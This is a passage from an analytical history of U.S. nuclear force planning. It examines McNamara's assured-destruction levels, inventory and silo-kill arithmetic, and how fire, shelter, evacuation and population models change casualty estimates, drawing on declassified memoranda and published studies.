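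The later estimates are even harder to reconcile with the explanation. In Enthoven and Smith's figures, 200 warheads destroy 72 percent of industry, up from 65 percent in the 1964 estimate. According to the State Department, McNamara used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress, including the one from January 1968, four months after the San Francisco speech. Either his staff had revised the industrial estimates again, or he had been rounding down in public. By the new figures, 200 warheads would have met the old two-thirds standard, but the standard stayed at one-half.

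The redefinition therefore probably explains why McNamara dropped the two-thirds figure, but it doesn't show that the criterion followed the estimates from year to year. The change also made little difference to the forces required. On the 1964 table, killing a quarter of the population takes about 310 warheads, if deaths rise evenly with each doubling of warheads between the rows. The same number would destroy about 70 percent of industry, so any force that met the population standard would also have met the industrial one, whether that was two-thirds or 50 percent.

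### Did the level come from the curve?

Some of the evidence suggests that McNamara's staff took the level from their calculations, and it might be little more than a description of a convenient target list. The 1964 memorandum ranks Soviet cities by size, and the 150 largest hold 27 percent of the population and 69 percent of industry, very close to the quarter and two-thirds whose loss McNamara said would destroy the country. When he compared missiles with bombers a few pages later, he assigned each the task of attacking about 150 cities containing those shares.

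The later range of 20 to 25 percent also fits the calculations. They show 400 delivered warheads killing 21 percent of the Soviet population with shelters and 28 percent without them, so that force would meet a standard starting at 20 percent in either case. An analyst who had already settled on 400 warheads would have found this range convenient.

These matches don't show whether the level or the target list came first, though. They also leave out the step that a true derivation would need, which is a place on the population curve where further killing stops being worth the cost. The number of warheads needed for each level, again estimated between the rows of the 1964 table, gives no such place:

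| Share of population killed | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | just under 100 |
| 20% | about 210 |
| 30% | about 445 |
| 40% | about 850 |

Each extra tenth of the population takes roughly twice as many warheads. A planner can use this to calculate how many warheads any level requires, but not to justify choosing 20 percent over 30. The industrial curve does flatten, but the industrial standard did not determine the size of the force.

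Enthoven and Smith called the level a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the President, Congress and apparently the public. They did not claim to have derived it. In 1964 McNamara used the equally modest phrase "seems reasonable to assume."

Kaysen saw the weakness in 1963, before there was an official percentage. The draft's tables gave the results for several sizes of missile force under pessimistic assumptions about both countries' weapons and defenses. With 950 Minuteman missiles, the United States would kill 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 45 percent of industry, and with 1,200 the figures would be 30 and 51 percent. Kaysen asked, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?"

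Kaysen doubted that the pessimistic case deserved much weight. It required six separate things to go badly, and if each had an even chance of doing so, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. This calculation favors his argument by treating the six as independent, since an intelligence agency that underestimated one Soviet program might well have underestimated others. Under the expected conditions, the two forces would kill 68 and 71 percent. The extra 250 missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years.

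Kaysen also noticed that McNamara gave a different justification each year for nearly the same number of missiles. He told Bundy that one possible explanation was that McNamara considered those numbers the least the armed services would accept. Kaysen expected Enthoven to respond by changing the argument but not the figures. Bundy came to a similar view, writing in his 1988 book, in a passage Krepon quotes, that McNamara chose 1,000 Minutemen as a number Congress would find "acceptably large," not one he could show to be necessary.

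Payne, in a paper that Brookings (2012) put online, complains that this approach lets people answer "how much is enough" with "apparent mathematical precision," and that it trained a whole generation of American officials and commentators. The complaint applies better to those who inherited the percentages than to McNamara, who had twice told the President that nobody could state the level precisely. But the numbers circulated without his disclaimers, and a figure like 25 percent next to a table of calculated deaths looks as if it had been calculated too.

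The evidence suggests that the level was a judgment, and that the curve made it cheap to meet. McNamara estimated in 1964 that 540 Minuteman launchers could attack the 150 cities on their own. They would cost $2.6 billion over five years, about a tenth of the $27 billion he was requesting for all strategic offense and defense. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities against missiles and aimed 300 of its own at the Minuteman silos, the attack would take 950 launchers and $4.5 billion. He could therefore set the level high and still tell the Air Force that it had enough.

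A stated level also gave McNamara a point at which to stop adding forces. Damage limiting offered no such point, because the list of Soviet weapons to hit kept growing. It mattered more that the level was fixed and that Congress would accept it than whether it was 20 or 25 percent.

### Would it have been enough?

About 27 million Soviet citizens, roughly one in seven, died in the Second World War, yet the Soviet state won the war and rebuilt, so a skeptic could doubt that its leaders would find heavy losses intolerable. According to the 1964 table, slightly more than 100 warheads would inflict the same death toll.

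McNamara's level meant about twice that many deaths, since 20 to 25 percent of 240 million is 48 to 60 million. The objection is stronger against lower standards. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a critique of minimum deterrence that looked ahead to the 1960s, used a test figure of 10 million Russian dead, well under half the wartime toll.

The Soviet Union's losses in the Second World War are also poor evidence that its leaders would choose to risk larger ones. Germany invaded, so Soviet leaders never weighed 27 million deaths against the benefits of staying out. Those deaths were spread over four years, while factories in the east kept producing weapons. A nuclear attack would kill twice as many people in a few hours or weeks and destroy most of the industry needed for recovery.

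RAND's own objection is more serious. It argued that in some crises Soviet leaders might believe that waiting risked far more than 10 million deaths, so striking first would look safer. The same reasoning applies to 60 million deaths. A leader who is convinced that an attack is coming compares the damage from retaliation with the damage from being hit first, and no fixed percentage can guarantee that retaliation looks worse. McNamara's level works best against the case he described, a deliberate attack by a government that could have stayed at peace.

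Other governments chose different levels. For years, British planners worked to what became known as the Moscow criterion, which required that Britain, acting alone, be able to destroy the Soviet capital despite its missile defenses. Moscow, the largest Soviet city on McNamara's list, had 7.3 million people, or 3 percent of the Soviet population, about an eighth of the share he had asked for in 1964. Britain settled for less partly because it could afford only a few missile submarines. But Moscow was also the seat of the Soviet government, and British planners were counting on Soviet leaders to care more about losing it than the number of deaths would suggest.

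## Why arsenals grew far beyond the flat of the curve

McNamara told Congress that 400 delivered warheads would be an adequate deterrent, yet the force he recommended for 1967 had 4,180 weapons on alert. Many of those weapons would never have reached their targets, and planners bought extra in case the losses were worse than they expected. Planners also wanted to hit Soviet missiles, bombers and air defenses, which the Soviet Union could add much faster than cities.

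### From delivered warheads to an inventory

To find how many warheads a country must own, planners divide the number they want to deliver by the share that would get through:

inventory = delivered warheads / (alert × survival × reliability × penetration)

Alert is the share of weapons ready to fire at any moment. Survival is the share of those that an enemy first strike would not destroy. Reliability is the share that work, and penetration is the share that get past enemy defenses.

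The September 1964 study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gives values for two of the four factors. It puts 90 percent of Minuteman missiles on alert and 60 percent of submarine missiles at sea within range. Reliability is 0.77 for both, the product of a 0.95 chance that a missile is in working order, a 0.9 chance that it launches properly and a 0.9 chance that it flies properly. The analysts left out losses to a Soviet attack at this stage, so the survival and penetration values below are only illustrative. Each column shows one way to deliver 400 single-warhead missiles.

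| | Minuteman, moderate losses | Minuteman, heavy losses | Submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Survival (illustrative) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reliability | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Penetration (illustrative) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share delivered | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Inventory needed | about 800 | about 2,400 | about 960 |

Because the factors multiply, moderate pessimism about several of them adds up quickly. Halving survival and cutting penetration by a third triples the force.

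McNamara had made the same kind of estimate in September 1961 for the force he wanted in 1965, which would have 3,440 weapons on alert. He estimated that 2,482 of them would reach their targets on optimistic assumptions, 1,107 in the middle case, and 399 in the worst case. The last figure is almost exactly the number he later called adequate. A planner who insisted on delivering 400 warheads even in the worst case therefore needed more than eight times as many on alert, plus the half of the bomber force not on alert.

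### Insurance against the worst case

By 1964 some critics were arguing that the United States could already destroy every major Soviet city several times over. McNamara (1964), in *Statement of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, told the Senate that this "overkill" argument simply scaled up the deaths at Hiroshima. By this reasoning, if 20 kilotons kill 100,000 people, then 10 megatons, 500 times as much, should kill 50 million, and a single B-47 bomber could carry the whole American deterrent. The arithmetic is wrong even if nobody shoots at the bomber, because the larger bomb is only about 63 times as large as the smaller one in equivalent megatons. McNamara himself objected that the critics ignored defenses, damage from the enemy's attack and weapons that fail. All of these were uncertain, so "extra insurance must be provided."

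Kermit Gordon, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, thought the country was buying too much destructive capacity. His 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* used a table from McNamara's latest draft. The table shows the damage the whole American force would do in 1969, after a Soviet first strike, with different numbers of Minuteman missiles. The draft set the goal at killing 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. The levels of a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry came a year later.

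| Minuteman missiles | Killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, the bombers and submarines could achieve assured destruction without any Minuteman missiles. The Minuteman force was needed for that goal only in the pessimistic case, and even then 950 missiles were almost enough.

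McNamara then added a hedge against threats worse than his intelligence agencies expected. In the Department of Defense memorandum of November 1965, he imagined a Soviet Union that had put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles and built more than 4,000 interceptors to shoot down American ones. He had no evidence that the Soviets were developing such warheads. A year later, he estimated that this combination would cost the Soviets about $30 billion over five years and raise their spending on strategic forces by about 40 percent. He called it "unlikely, but possible," and recommended spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon, a submarine missile that would carry several warheads.

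He also wanted protection against the failure of a whole type of weapon. The 1965 memorandum gives the cost of using either more missiles or B-52 bombers to make up for missiles that performed worse than planned.

| Missile performance, as a share of the planned value | Extra missiles ($ billion) | B-52s ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 5.3 |

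The missile column fits the inventory formula. If missiles achieve a share e of their planned performance, the country needs 1/e times as many, at an extra cost of $3 billion × (1/e − 1). This cost rises faster and faster as e falls, because the added missiles have the same fault as the old ones. Bombers do not share the fault and only have to cover the targets that the missiles miss, so their cost rises linearly, at about $6.6 billion × (1 − e). The two costs are equal when e is about 0.45. McNamara put the break-even point at about half.

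Missiles were therefore the cheaper hedge unless they failed very badly. McNamara kept bombers anyway, partly because they forced the Soviet Union to pay for two kinds of defense. He judged that the missiles alone could do unacceptable damage after a Soviet first strike, and that the 255 newest B-52s could do so if every missile failed. In 1966 he again kept enough bombers to deliver the full payload required for assured destruction. The requirement thus grew from 400 delivered warheads to at least two forces that could each deliver the equivalent.

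He did set limits, though. He refused to start full development of a new bomber that would have cost $8.9 billion for 200 aircraft, and he planned to retire 345 older B-52s.

### Targets that multiply

American planners soon aimed at more than cities. In early 1949 their war plan assigned 133 atomic bombs to 75 Soviet cities (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). A military panel concluded that even a perfectly executed attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent and would not make the Soviet Union surrender. By the mid-1950s General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, had a list of 954 targets connected with Soviet air power alone, including bomber bases, control centers and weapons stores. He thought that the threat to these targets, rather than to cities, deterred professional soldiers.

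In McNamara's 1961 target list for 1967, only 200 of the 1,350 to 2,200 aim points, or 9 to 15 percent, were in cities and industry. The list included 300 air defense targets mainly because American bombers had to fly past them, so buying bombers had lengthened it. It also included 50 to 200 soft sites, where long-range missiles stood unprotected above ground, because they threatened the United States. The largest and least certain entry was 400 to 1,100 hard sites, meaning missiles in silos. McNamara had no evidence yet that the Soviets were building silos, but he thought they would be the logical next step.

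The Soviet Union built hardened launchers for long-range missiles more slowly than Robert McNamara had allowed for. It had 78 in mid-1965, and his staff expected about 300 by mid-1967, fewer than the low end of his 1961 range. But the number kept rising, and by late 1966 he expected 630 to 900 in 1971.

American missiles were part of the reason the number of Soviet targets grew. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans saw Soviet forces, and that they were putting new small missiles in scattered silos because they wanted to protect them. Building more American warheads thus encouraged the Soviets to build more silos, which gave American planners more targets.

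### The arithmetic of a silo

If one warhead has a chance p of destroying a silo, and warheads succeed or fail independently, then n warheads destroy it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

The 1964 study used p = 0.6 for a warhead that works and arrives. For 500 silos, this gives:

| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying the silo | Added by the last warhead | Silos left out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
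| 1 | 60% | 60 points | 200 |
| 2 | 84% | 24 points | 80 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points | 32 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points | 13 |

The second warhead fired at a silo adds 0.4 times as much expected destruction as the first, so each silo it destroys costs two and a half times as much. For the third warhead, the cost per silo is more than six times that of the first. The drop is steeper with a better warhead. At p = 0.9, the study's analysts calculated, the second warhead costs ten times as much as the first per silo destroyed. They concluded that one reliable warhead per silo was a good buy compared with other ways of limiting damage, but that a second was not unless the attacker could see whether the first had worked before firing again.

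This curve flattens even faster than the one for cities, but it describes a single silo. When the Soviet Union builds another, the first warhead aimed at it has the full 60 percent chance of destroying it. A planner with a growing list of silos therefore always has good uses for more warheads.

The defender can exploit this by building more silos. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 warheads for those 500 silos and accepts that 80 will survive. If the defender builds 100 more silos, the attacker can put two warheads on each with another 200, but 96 silos will then survive. Getting back to 80 takes about 167 third warheads, since each raises the chance of destroying its silo by only 9.6 percentage points. The attacker needs about 367 new warheads to offset 100 new silos.

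The costs did not always favor the defender, however. The 1964 study estimated what the Soviet Union would need to spend on land-based missiles to be sure that a million pounds of missile payload survived an American attack. It would need $6 billion if the United States spent $2 billion on offensive missiles, and $18 billion if the United States spent $10 billion. The extra $8 billion of American spending would thus force the Soviets to spend another $12 billion, because they would have to spread their payload over many small missiles, which cost more per pound than a few large ones. The Soviets could avoid the problem by putting missiles on submarines, which an attacker must first find. Finding them is still the hard part today, and AI may matter there.

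Arsenals also grew because planners wanted to be nearly certain of destroying their targets. The first unified American war plan, which took effect in 1961, covered the whole range of Soviet targets. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites the historian David Rosenberg's evidence that the plan's authors wanted as much as a 97 percent chance of destroying the first 200 aim points. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of success, reaching 97 percent takes four weapons per target. The same formula applies to cities, with p as the chance that the bomb arrives, because a city is easy to destroy but a bomber may crash on takeoff or be shot down.

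Delivering 1,000 working warheads takes about 1,450 single-warhead missiles at the study's planning factor of 0.69, even before the enemy destroys any. That is more Minutemen than McNamara ever bought. MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) addressed this by putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile. McNamara planned to have 600 Minuteman missiles with one warhead and 400 with three by 1972, which would raise the number of warheads to 1,800 while keeping the number of missiles at 1,000. The study's analysts had seen the appeal of MIRV two years before the Poseidon recommendation, because a missile with one warhead can destroy at most one silo, however accurate it becomes.

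A Soviet Union with MIRV could do the same to American silos. In McNamara's unlikely worst case, the Soviets would have 150 large missiles with six warheads each by 1973, giving them 900 warheads to use against 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### McNamara's claim against his own figures

McNamara's 1961 memorandum includes the figures needed to check his claim that the services' extra $10 billion of forces ran into strongly diminishing returns. The table shows what percentage of each type of target his force and the services' force would each destroy after a Soviet first strike, in the middle case.

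| Target | Aim points, 1967 | McNamara, 1965 | Services, 1965 | McNamara, 1967 | Services, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and industry | 200 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| Bomber bases | 150 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| Support airfields | 50 | 52 | 76 | 72 | 96 |
| Air defenses | 300 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 67 |
| Nuclear storage and production | 50 | 69 | 69 | 46 | 79 |
| Naval and submarine bases | 50 | 62 | 62 | 54 | 54 |
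| Soft medium-range missile sites | 50–200 | 45 | 80 | 85 | 92 |
| Soft long-range missile sites | 50–200 | 45 | 88 | 82 | 97 |
| Hard long-range missile sites | 400–1,100 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 25 |

McNamara was plainly right about cities, because the services' extra missiles and bombers would have added nothing. Damage to cities stayed on the flat of the curve even when most of the weapons failed. For his own 1965 force, weapons delivered fall from 2,482 in the optimistic case to 399 in the pessimistic one, but damage to the largest cities falls only from 88 to 69 percent, while the share of hard missile sites destroyed falls from 71 to 1 percent.

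For military targets, his claim is hard to defend. In 1965 the services' force would have destroyed 88 percent of the soft long-range missile sites, and his would have destroyed 45 percent. In 1967 his force would have destroyed about 640 military targets and theirs about 890, using the middle of each range where the number of sites was uncertain. That is 39 percent more targets for 31 percent more money. At the low and high ends of the ranges, the gain is 35 and 42 percent, so by this count the returns did not diminish.

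Counting destroyed targets treats a radar station and a missile silo as equal. McNamara had a better argument, based on how much of the Soviet force would survive. If the Soviets had 750 silos, the middle of his range, his force would have left about 700 missiles and the services' force about 560. Each of those missiles could destroy an American city, and Soviet submarines would carry more. McNamara wrote that trying to disarm the Soviet Union was "almost certainly infeasible," since it could defeat the attempt at relatively low cost. By this argument, spending $10 billion to reduce the surviving missiles from 700 to 560 would add very little safety, however many targets it destroyed.

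Later events also helped him. The services' advantage in 1965 came mostly from soft missile sites. He had allowed for 100 to 300 such sites with long-range missiles, but the Soviets had only 146 soft launchers in mid-1965, or about 73 sites at two missiles per site. His staff expected silos to gradually replace them, so much of the extra force would have lost its best targets within a few years.

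Diminishing returns do not determine when to stop buying missiles. Major W. Y. Smith of the White House staff (not Enthoven's co-author) showed this in 1963, using McNamara's estimates of how many Americans and West Europeans would survive a war that began with an American first strike. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, he calculated that going from 950 to 1,400 Minutemen would cost about $2.7 billion and save 45 million people, or about $60 a life. He wrote that it was "still 'profitable' to build missiles" as long as the next one was worth more than it cost. Smith was showing that McNamara's method led to 1,400 missiles, not recommending that number. He also wondered whether it was absurd to put a price on life in this way.

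Smith's number depends heavily on who attacks first. Kaysen considered a war that the Soviet Union started, with enough warning for American missiles to hit part of the Soviet force. In comments published by the Office of the Historian, he noted that 250 more Minutemen would cut American deaths from 84.5 million to 81 million. The missiles would cost a billion dollars, or nearly $290 per life saved, about five times Smith's figure. Both figures are so low that a government that believed them would have kept building. McNamara stopped because he did not expect the reduction in deaths to last once the Soviets responded.

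### Why a thousand

The growing target list explains much of the rise in warheads but not the number of Minutemen. Kaysen compared McNamara's plans from three successive years. The list of Soviet targets fell from 1,775 in the 1961 plan to 1,540 in the 1963 plan, and the fixed missile targets on it fell from 925 to 550. The planned American missile force hardly changed, from 1,987 to 1,972. If the number of targets had determined the size of the force, the force should have shrunk too.

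Kennedy's advisers had disagreed from the start about the size of the strategic program. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), Taylor, then the president's military adviser, reported that the armed services thought it too small and that a number of Kennedy's staff thought it too big. The National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962) records Kennedy's own doubts a year later. If the purpose was to deter, he said, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building."

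In late 1963 the Budget Bureau tried to slow the program, proposing 850 Minutemen by mid-1966 instead of 950 and leaving the eventual goal of 1,200 alone. McNamara refused at a meeting on November 27, according to Keeny (1963), in *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*, and the question went to President Johnson. When Gordon made his case to Johnson, he listed the arguments on the other side. One was that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget with no further growth in strategic forces. Kaysen also chose not to press for 950 missiles, partly because he did not want to give "Goldwaterism" a target. (Barry Goldwater, a hawkish senator, was about to run for president.)

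So evidence from the time supports Bundy's later view that McNamara settled on 1,000 as a number Congress would find large enough. There was also an analytical case for 1,000, the smallest force in Gordon's table that reaches 30 percent of the population and half of industry in the pessimistic case. But 950 missiles would have fallen only one percentage point short on population, and the 30 percent threshold was itself a judgment. The difference in estimated damage between 950 and 1,200 missiles was so small that McNamara could choose a number for political reasons without contradicting the analysis.

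### New silos

The number of Chinese cities worth targeting has changed little in recent years, but the number of Chinese silos has grown quickly. Since about 2020 China has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three fields in its northern deserts. Aiming two American warheads at each silo would take 640, or about 40 percent of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States and Russia each. That treaty, the last to limit the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February 2026. China has not filled all the silos, but an attacker who cannot tell which ones hold missiles has to aim at the empty ones too.

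## How far the curve moves when its assumptions change

McNamara could tell the Air Force it had enough weapons only because he had an estimate of how many people each delivered warhead would kill. That estimate depended on which of a warhead's effects kill people, where people are when the warheads arrive, and how closely together they live. Changing one of these assumptions can move the curve of deaths a long way, just as the industrial curve dropped in 1965 when his staff redefined industry.

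### Three counts of the same attack

In 2001 McKinzie and colleagues calculated how many people one American submarine could kill in Russia if it aimed 192 warheads of 475 kilotons, about 117 equivalent megatons in all, at the most crowded places in European Russia. They did the same for 150 land-based missiles aimed across the whole country, each with one 300-kiloton warhead, about 67 equivalent megatons in all. All the warheads explode in the air. The table shows the deaths under three models of how the explosions kill people.

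| Attack | Everyone in reinforced-concrete buildings | Standard blast model | Mass fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 submarine warheads | 17.6 million | 34.9 million | 54.3 million |
| 150 land-based warheads | 9.4 million | 31.5 million | 56.2 million |

Russia had 152 million people at the time, so the submarine would kill 12, 23 or 36 percent of them. Only the last figure meets McNamara's old standard of a quarter of the population.

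The models differ mainly in how far from the explosion people die. A 475-kiloton airburst severely damages ordinary concrete-framed buildings out to about 2.1 kilometers, and the first model counts everyone within that distance as dead. Between 2.1 and 3 kilometers, where damage is moderate, it counts one person in ten as dead. McKinzie and colleagues called this model highly conservative. The standard blast model takes the death rate at each overpressure in Hiroshima and applies it wherever a larger weapon produces the same overpressure. The fire model counts everyone within about 9 kilometers as dead, an area nearly 18 times that of the 2.1-kilometer circle, but deaths only triple because fewer people live far from the aim points and many of the burning circles overlap.

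If the warheads exploded on the ground instead, fallout would bring the total of dead and injured close to 60 million and hide most of the difference between the models.

### Why fire reaches further than blast

The fire model comes from the physicist Theodore Postol's *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986), which starts from the different rates at which blast and heat ranges grow with yield. The range of a given overpressure grows as the cube root of the yield. Heat passes outward through a surface instead of filling a volume, so its range grows as the square root, though absorption by the air reduces it. A one-megaton weapon has 80 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which Postol put at 12.5 kilotons, so its blast reaches 4.3 times as far and its heat, in perfectly clear air, 8.9 times as far.

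Hiroshima's death rates are a poor guide to larger weapons because a larger weapon delivers more heat at the same blast pressure. At 5 psi of overpressure, the heat was 12 to 13 calories per square centimeter at Hiroshima, but it is about 45 for a one-megaton burst.

Postol estimated that one megaton could start a mass fire out to 12 kilometers on a clear day. At that distance the heat would still light curtains and thin fabrics, while the blast would break windows and interior walls, overturn stoves and open gas lines. Fires would start at about the same time across some 450 square kilometers, roughly 40 times the area that burned at Hiroshima. The rising hot air would draw in wind along the ground, which would fan the separate fires until they merged. Postol cites calculations that the average air temperature would exceed the boiling point of water, even in a lightly built-up American city.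 Basements would offer little safety. German medical teams found that carbon monoxide, which seeped into shelters, was the main cause of death in the great incendiary raids of the Second World War.

Postol estimated the deaths from an attack with one such warhead on each of the 100 largest American cities. The blast model gives 14 to 15 million. If fire kills everyone within 9.5 to 13 kilometers, deaths rise to 36 to 56 million. Under a much milder assumption, that the fires kill only people injured by the blast, the figure is 27 to 33 million, about twice that of the blast model.

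By his estimate, 101 one-megaton warheads aimed at military industries would kill 25 to 37 million people, more than the blast model's estimate for the attack on city centers.

Equivalent megatons are also a less accurate measure of destruction when fire is included. Postol put the fire radius of a 100-kiloton warhead at about 4.5 kilometers. By his estimate, ten of them would burn about 1.4 times the area that a single one-megaton weapon would, although their equivalent megatonnage is 2.15 times as large. Splitting a missile's payload among many small warheads therefore gains less if fire causes most of the deaths.

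Postol repeatedly described the fire radius as highly uncertain. Fog or low cloud could shorten it, and snow or a high cloud layer that reflected the heat downward could extend it to 15 or 17 kilometers. An error of 10 to 15 percent in the radius changes the estimated deaths by 20 to 30 percent. He was least sure about the smaller weapons, because many people might walk out of a fire with a radius of only 4.5 kilometers.

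### Why planners left fire out

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden blames the habits of the planning organizations. Air Force analysts learned to predict blast damage during the Second World War, had a numerical system for it by the early 1950s, and then organized their research around improving that system. In the nuclear tests of the 1950s, engineers fireproofed the houses they put near the explosions to measure the effects of blast alone. Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads than its own war plans needed.

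*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) takes its title from a report that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, sent to his senior officers in December 1960. Burke thought the new national war plan demanded too much damage and ignored fire. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, made the same complaint. The war planners answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and that nobody could predict them.

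In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode worked for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, on a method of predicting fire damage. He thought fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the war-planning staff, cancelled the work. He told Eden that "fire is gravy," meaning that it only added to the damage and didn't need to be measured.

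The physicist Peter Zimmerman, reviewing Eden's book in 2005, argued that no reliable way of calculating mass fires existed until the 1980s. He thought Eden had mistaken ordinary bureaucratic inertia for a conspiracy. He also objected to her main example, a warhead exploding close to the ground, because a planner would choose a higher burst to spread the blast further. That objection does not affect Postol's comparison, which uses an airburst at a height equivalent to Hiroshima's. Brode wrote in to defend the book as carefully researched.

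Evidence from the time shows that the doubts were real. The January 1964 study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering set aside high-altitude bursts that would increase the heat, as measures of "lower confidence." In 1979 *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described contradictory tests of whether the blast wave, which arrives after most of the heat, blows the fires out. The question is still unsettled. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) states that blast can extinguish flames but can also leave smoldering rubble that grows into larger fires. It adds that nobody has good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities, and that past city fires may be a poor guide.

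Doubt about fire justifies leaving it out only when estimating the damage an attack is sure to cause. McNamara wanted that estimate, and a count based on blast alone gives a cautious minimum. But his staff also used the count to work out how many warheads the country needed, which added a hidden margin to the ones he had already allowed for missiles that failed or never got through. The fire figures err on the high side because they assume clear weather and a mass fire at every aim point. The most likely toll from the submarine attack is probably between 35 and 54 million.

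### Shelters

In McNamara's tables, a nationwide fallout shelter program would reduce the share of the Soviet population killed by 400 warheads from 28 to 21 percent. That would save 17 million people but no factories.

The effect of shelters looks larger in warheads than in percentage points. With shelters, killing a quarter of the population takes about 525 warheads instead of about 310, again estimating between the rows of his table. That is 1.7 times as many, and the ratio is about the same for killing 20 or 30 percent.

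Shelters would have made more difference in the United States, according to the January 1964 study. It assumed that 400 five-megaton Soviet missiles would explode on the ground in American cities and that another 5,000 megatons would hit military targets. The fallout from these explosions is probably why shelters helped so much. The Soviet Union would need 100 missiles to kill half of Americans without a shelter program, and 450 if everyone had a fallout shelter.

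| Civil defense program | Cost | Survivors of 400 missiles | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | – |
| Fallout shelters for 70 million | $0.07 billion | 38% | $0.01 billion |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $5.8 billion | 52% | $0.4 billion |
| Blast shelters added in 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | $1.7 billion |
| Blast shelters added in 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 60% | $3.1 billion |

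The study divided each program's total cost by all the lives it saved, which made the last program appear to cost $0.75 billion a point. The right-hand column divides only the extra cost by the extra survivors, as Enthoven would have wanted. The returns to civil defense also flattened after the first $6 billion.

### Evacuation

Evacuating cities affects the curve more than shelters do, because it changes the curve's shape. The 1979 study by Science Applications, whose data on Soviet towns went into the Q and A method, described Soviet plans for a buffer zone 8 nautical miles wide around each major city. People who moved beyond it would be exposed to at most 1.4 psi from a megaton weapon exploding at the city's edge.

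Suppose a million people live in a city with a radius of 3 nautical miles. A one-megaton warhead is lethal over about 15 square miles, or 40 percent of the city, so the first one kills about 400,000 people. If the same people were spread evenly over the ring between 11 and 20 nautical miles from the center, the warhead would cover 1.3 percent of the ring and kill about 13,000, leaving fallout aside. Each later warhead would also kill about 13,000, so the curve would be nearly a straight line, with no diminishing returns until the warheads had covered the ring.

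Real estimates were less dramatic, partly because they included fallout. *The Effects of Nuclear War* summarizes figures from several government agencies for a large American retaliation against Soviet military and economic targets. It would kill 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population if people stayed at home and 9 to 14 percent if they had left the cities. With the population itself added to the target list, the ranges were 40 to 50 percent and 22 to 26 percent. (The agencies assumed different degrees of shelter, so the comparison is rough.)

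An attacker could thus still kill about a quarter of an evacuated population, but only by targeting the evacuees. The Science Applications analysts warned that the attacker would have to find them, which put new demands on intelligence and communications, and take warheads away from industrial targets. The government estimates also left out whether people could stay in the countryside for long. A government that emptied its cities for months during a crisis would wreck much of its own economy.

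### Where people live

McKinzie and colleagues also calculated how many 475-kiloton warheads it would take to threaten a quarter of the people in various countries, using population data for 1999. They drew non-overlapping circles with a radius of 9 kilometers around the most crowded places and counted everyone inside.

| Country | A quarter of the population | Warheads | People per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
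| Russia | 38 million | 51 | 744,000 |
| United Kingdom | 14 million | 19 | 742,000 |
| United States | 65 million | 124 | 522,000 |
| China | 320 million | 368 | 870,000 |

Americans are harder to reach because they live in sprawling suburbs. Threatening a quarter of China's population takes the most warheads because that quarter is so large, even though each warhead threatens more people there than in any other country in the table. The Chinese figure is also the most likely to be out of date. About a third of Chinese people lived in towns and cities in 1999 and about two-thirds do now, so an attacker would probably need fewer warheads today, despite population growth.

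All these numbers are low because they are based on the assumptions that fire kills everyone in every circle and that every warhead arrives. Under the standard blast model, even the submarine's 192 warheads, nearly four times the 51 in the table, would kill slightly less than a quarter of Russians, although the submarine could reach only European Russia.

Fifty-one of these warheads come to 31 equivalent megatons, a tenth of the 310 McNamara would have needed in 1964. Fire explains much of the gap. Some of the rest is because Russia in 1999 was considerably more urban than the Soviet Union he was planning against.

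### What the curve never counted

The vertical axis shows people killed and factories destroyed soon after the attack. The agencies whose estimates appear in *The Effects of Nuclear War* admitted that recovery would have been more meaningful to measure, but they had no way to do so, and wrote that nobody had yet formulated the questions properly.

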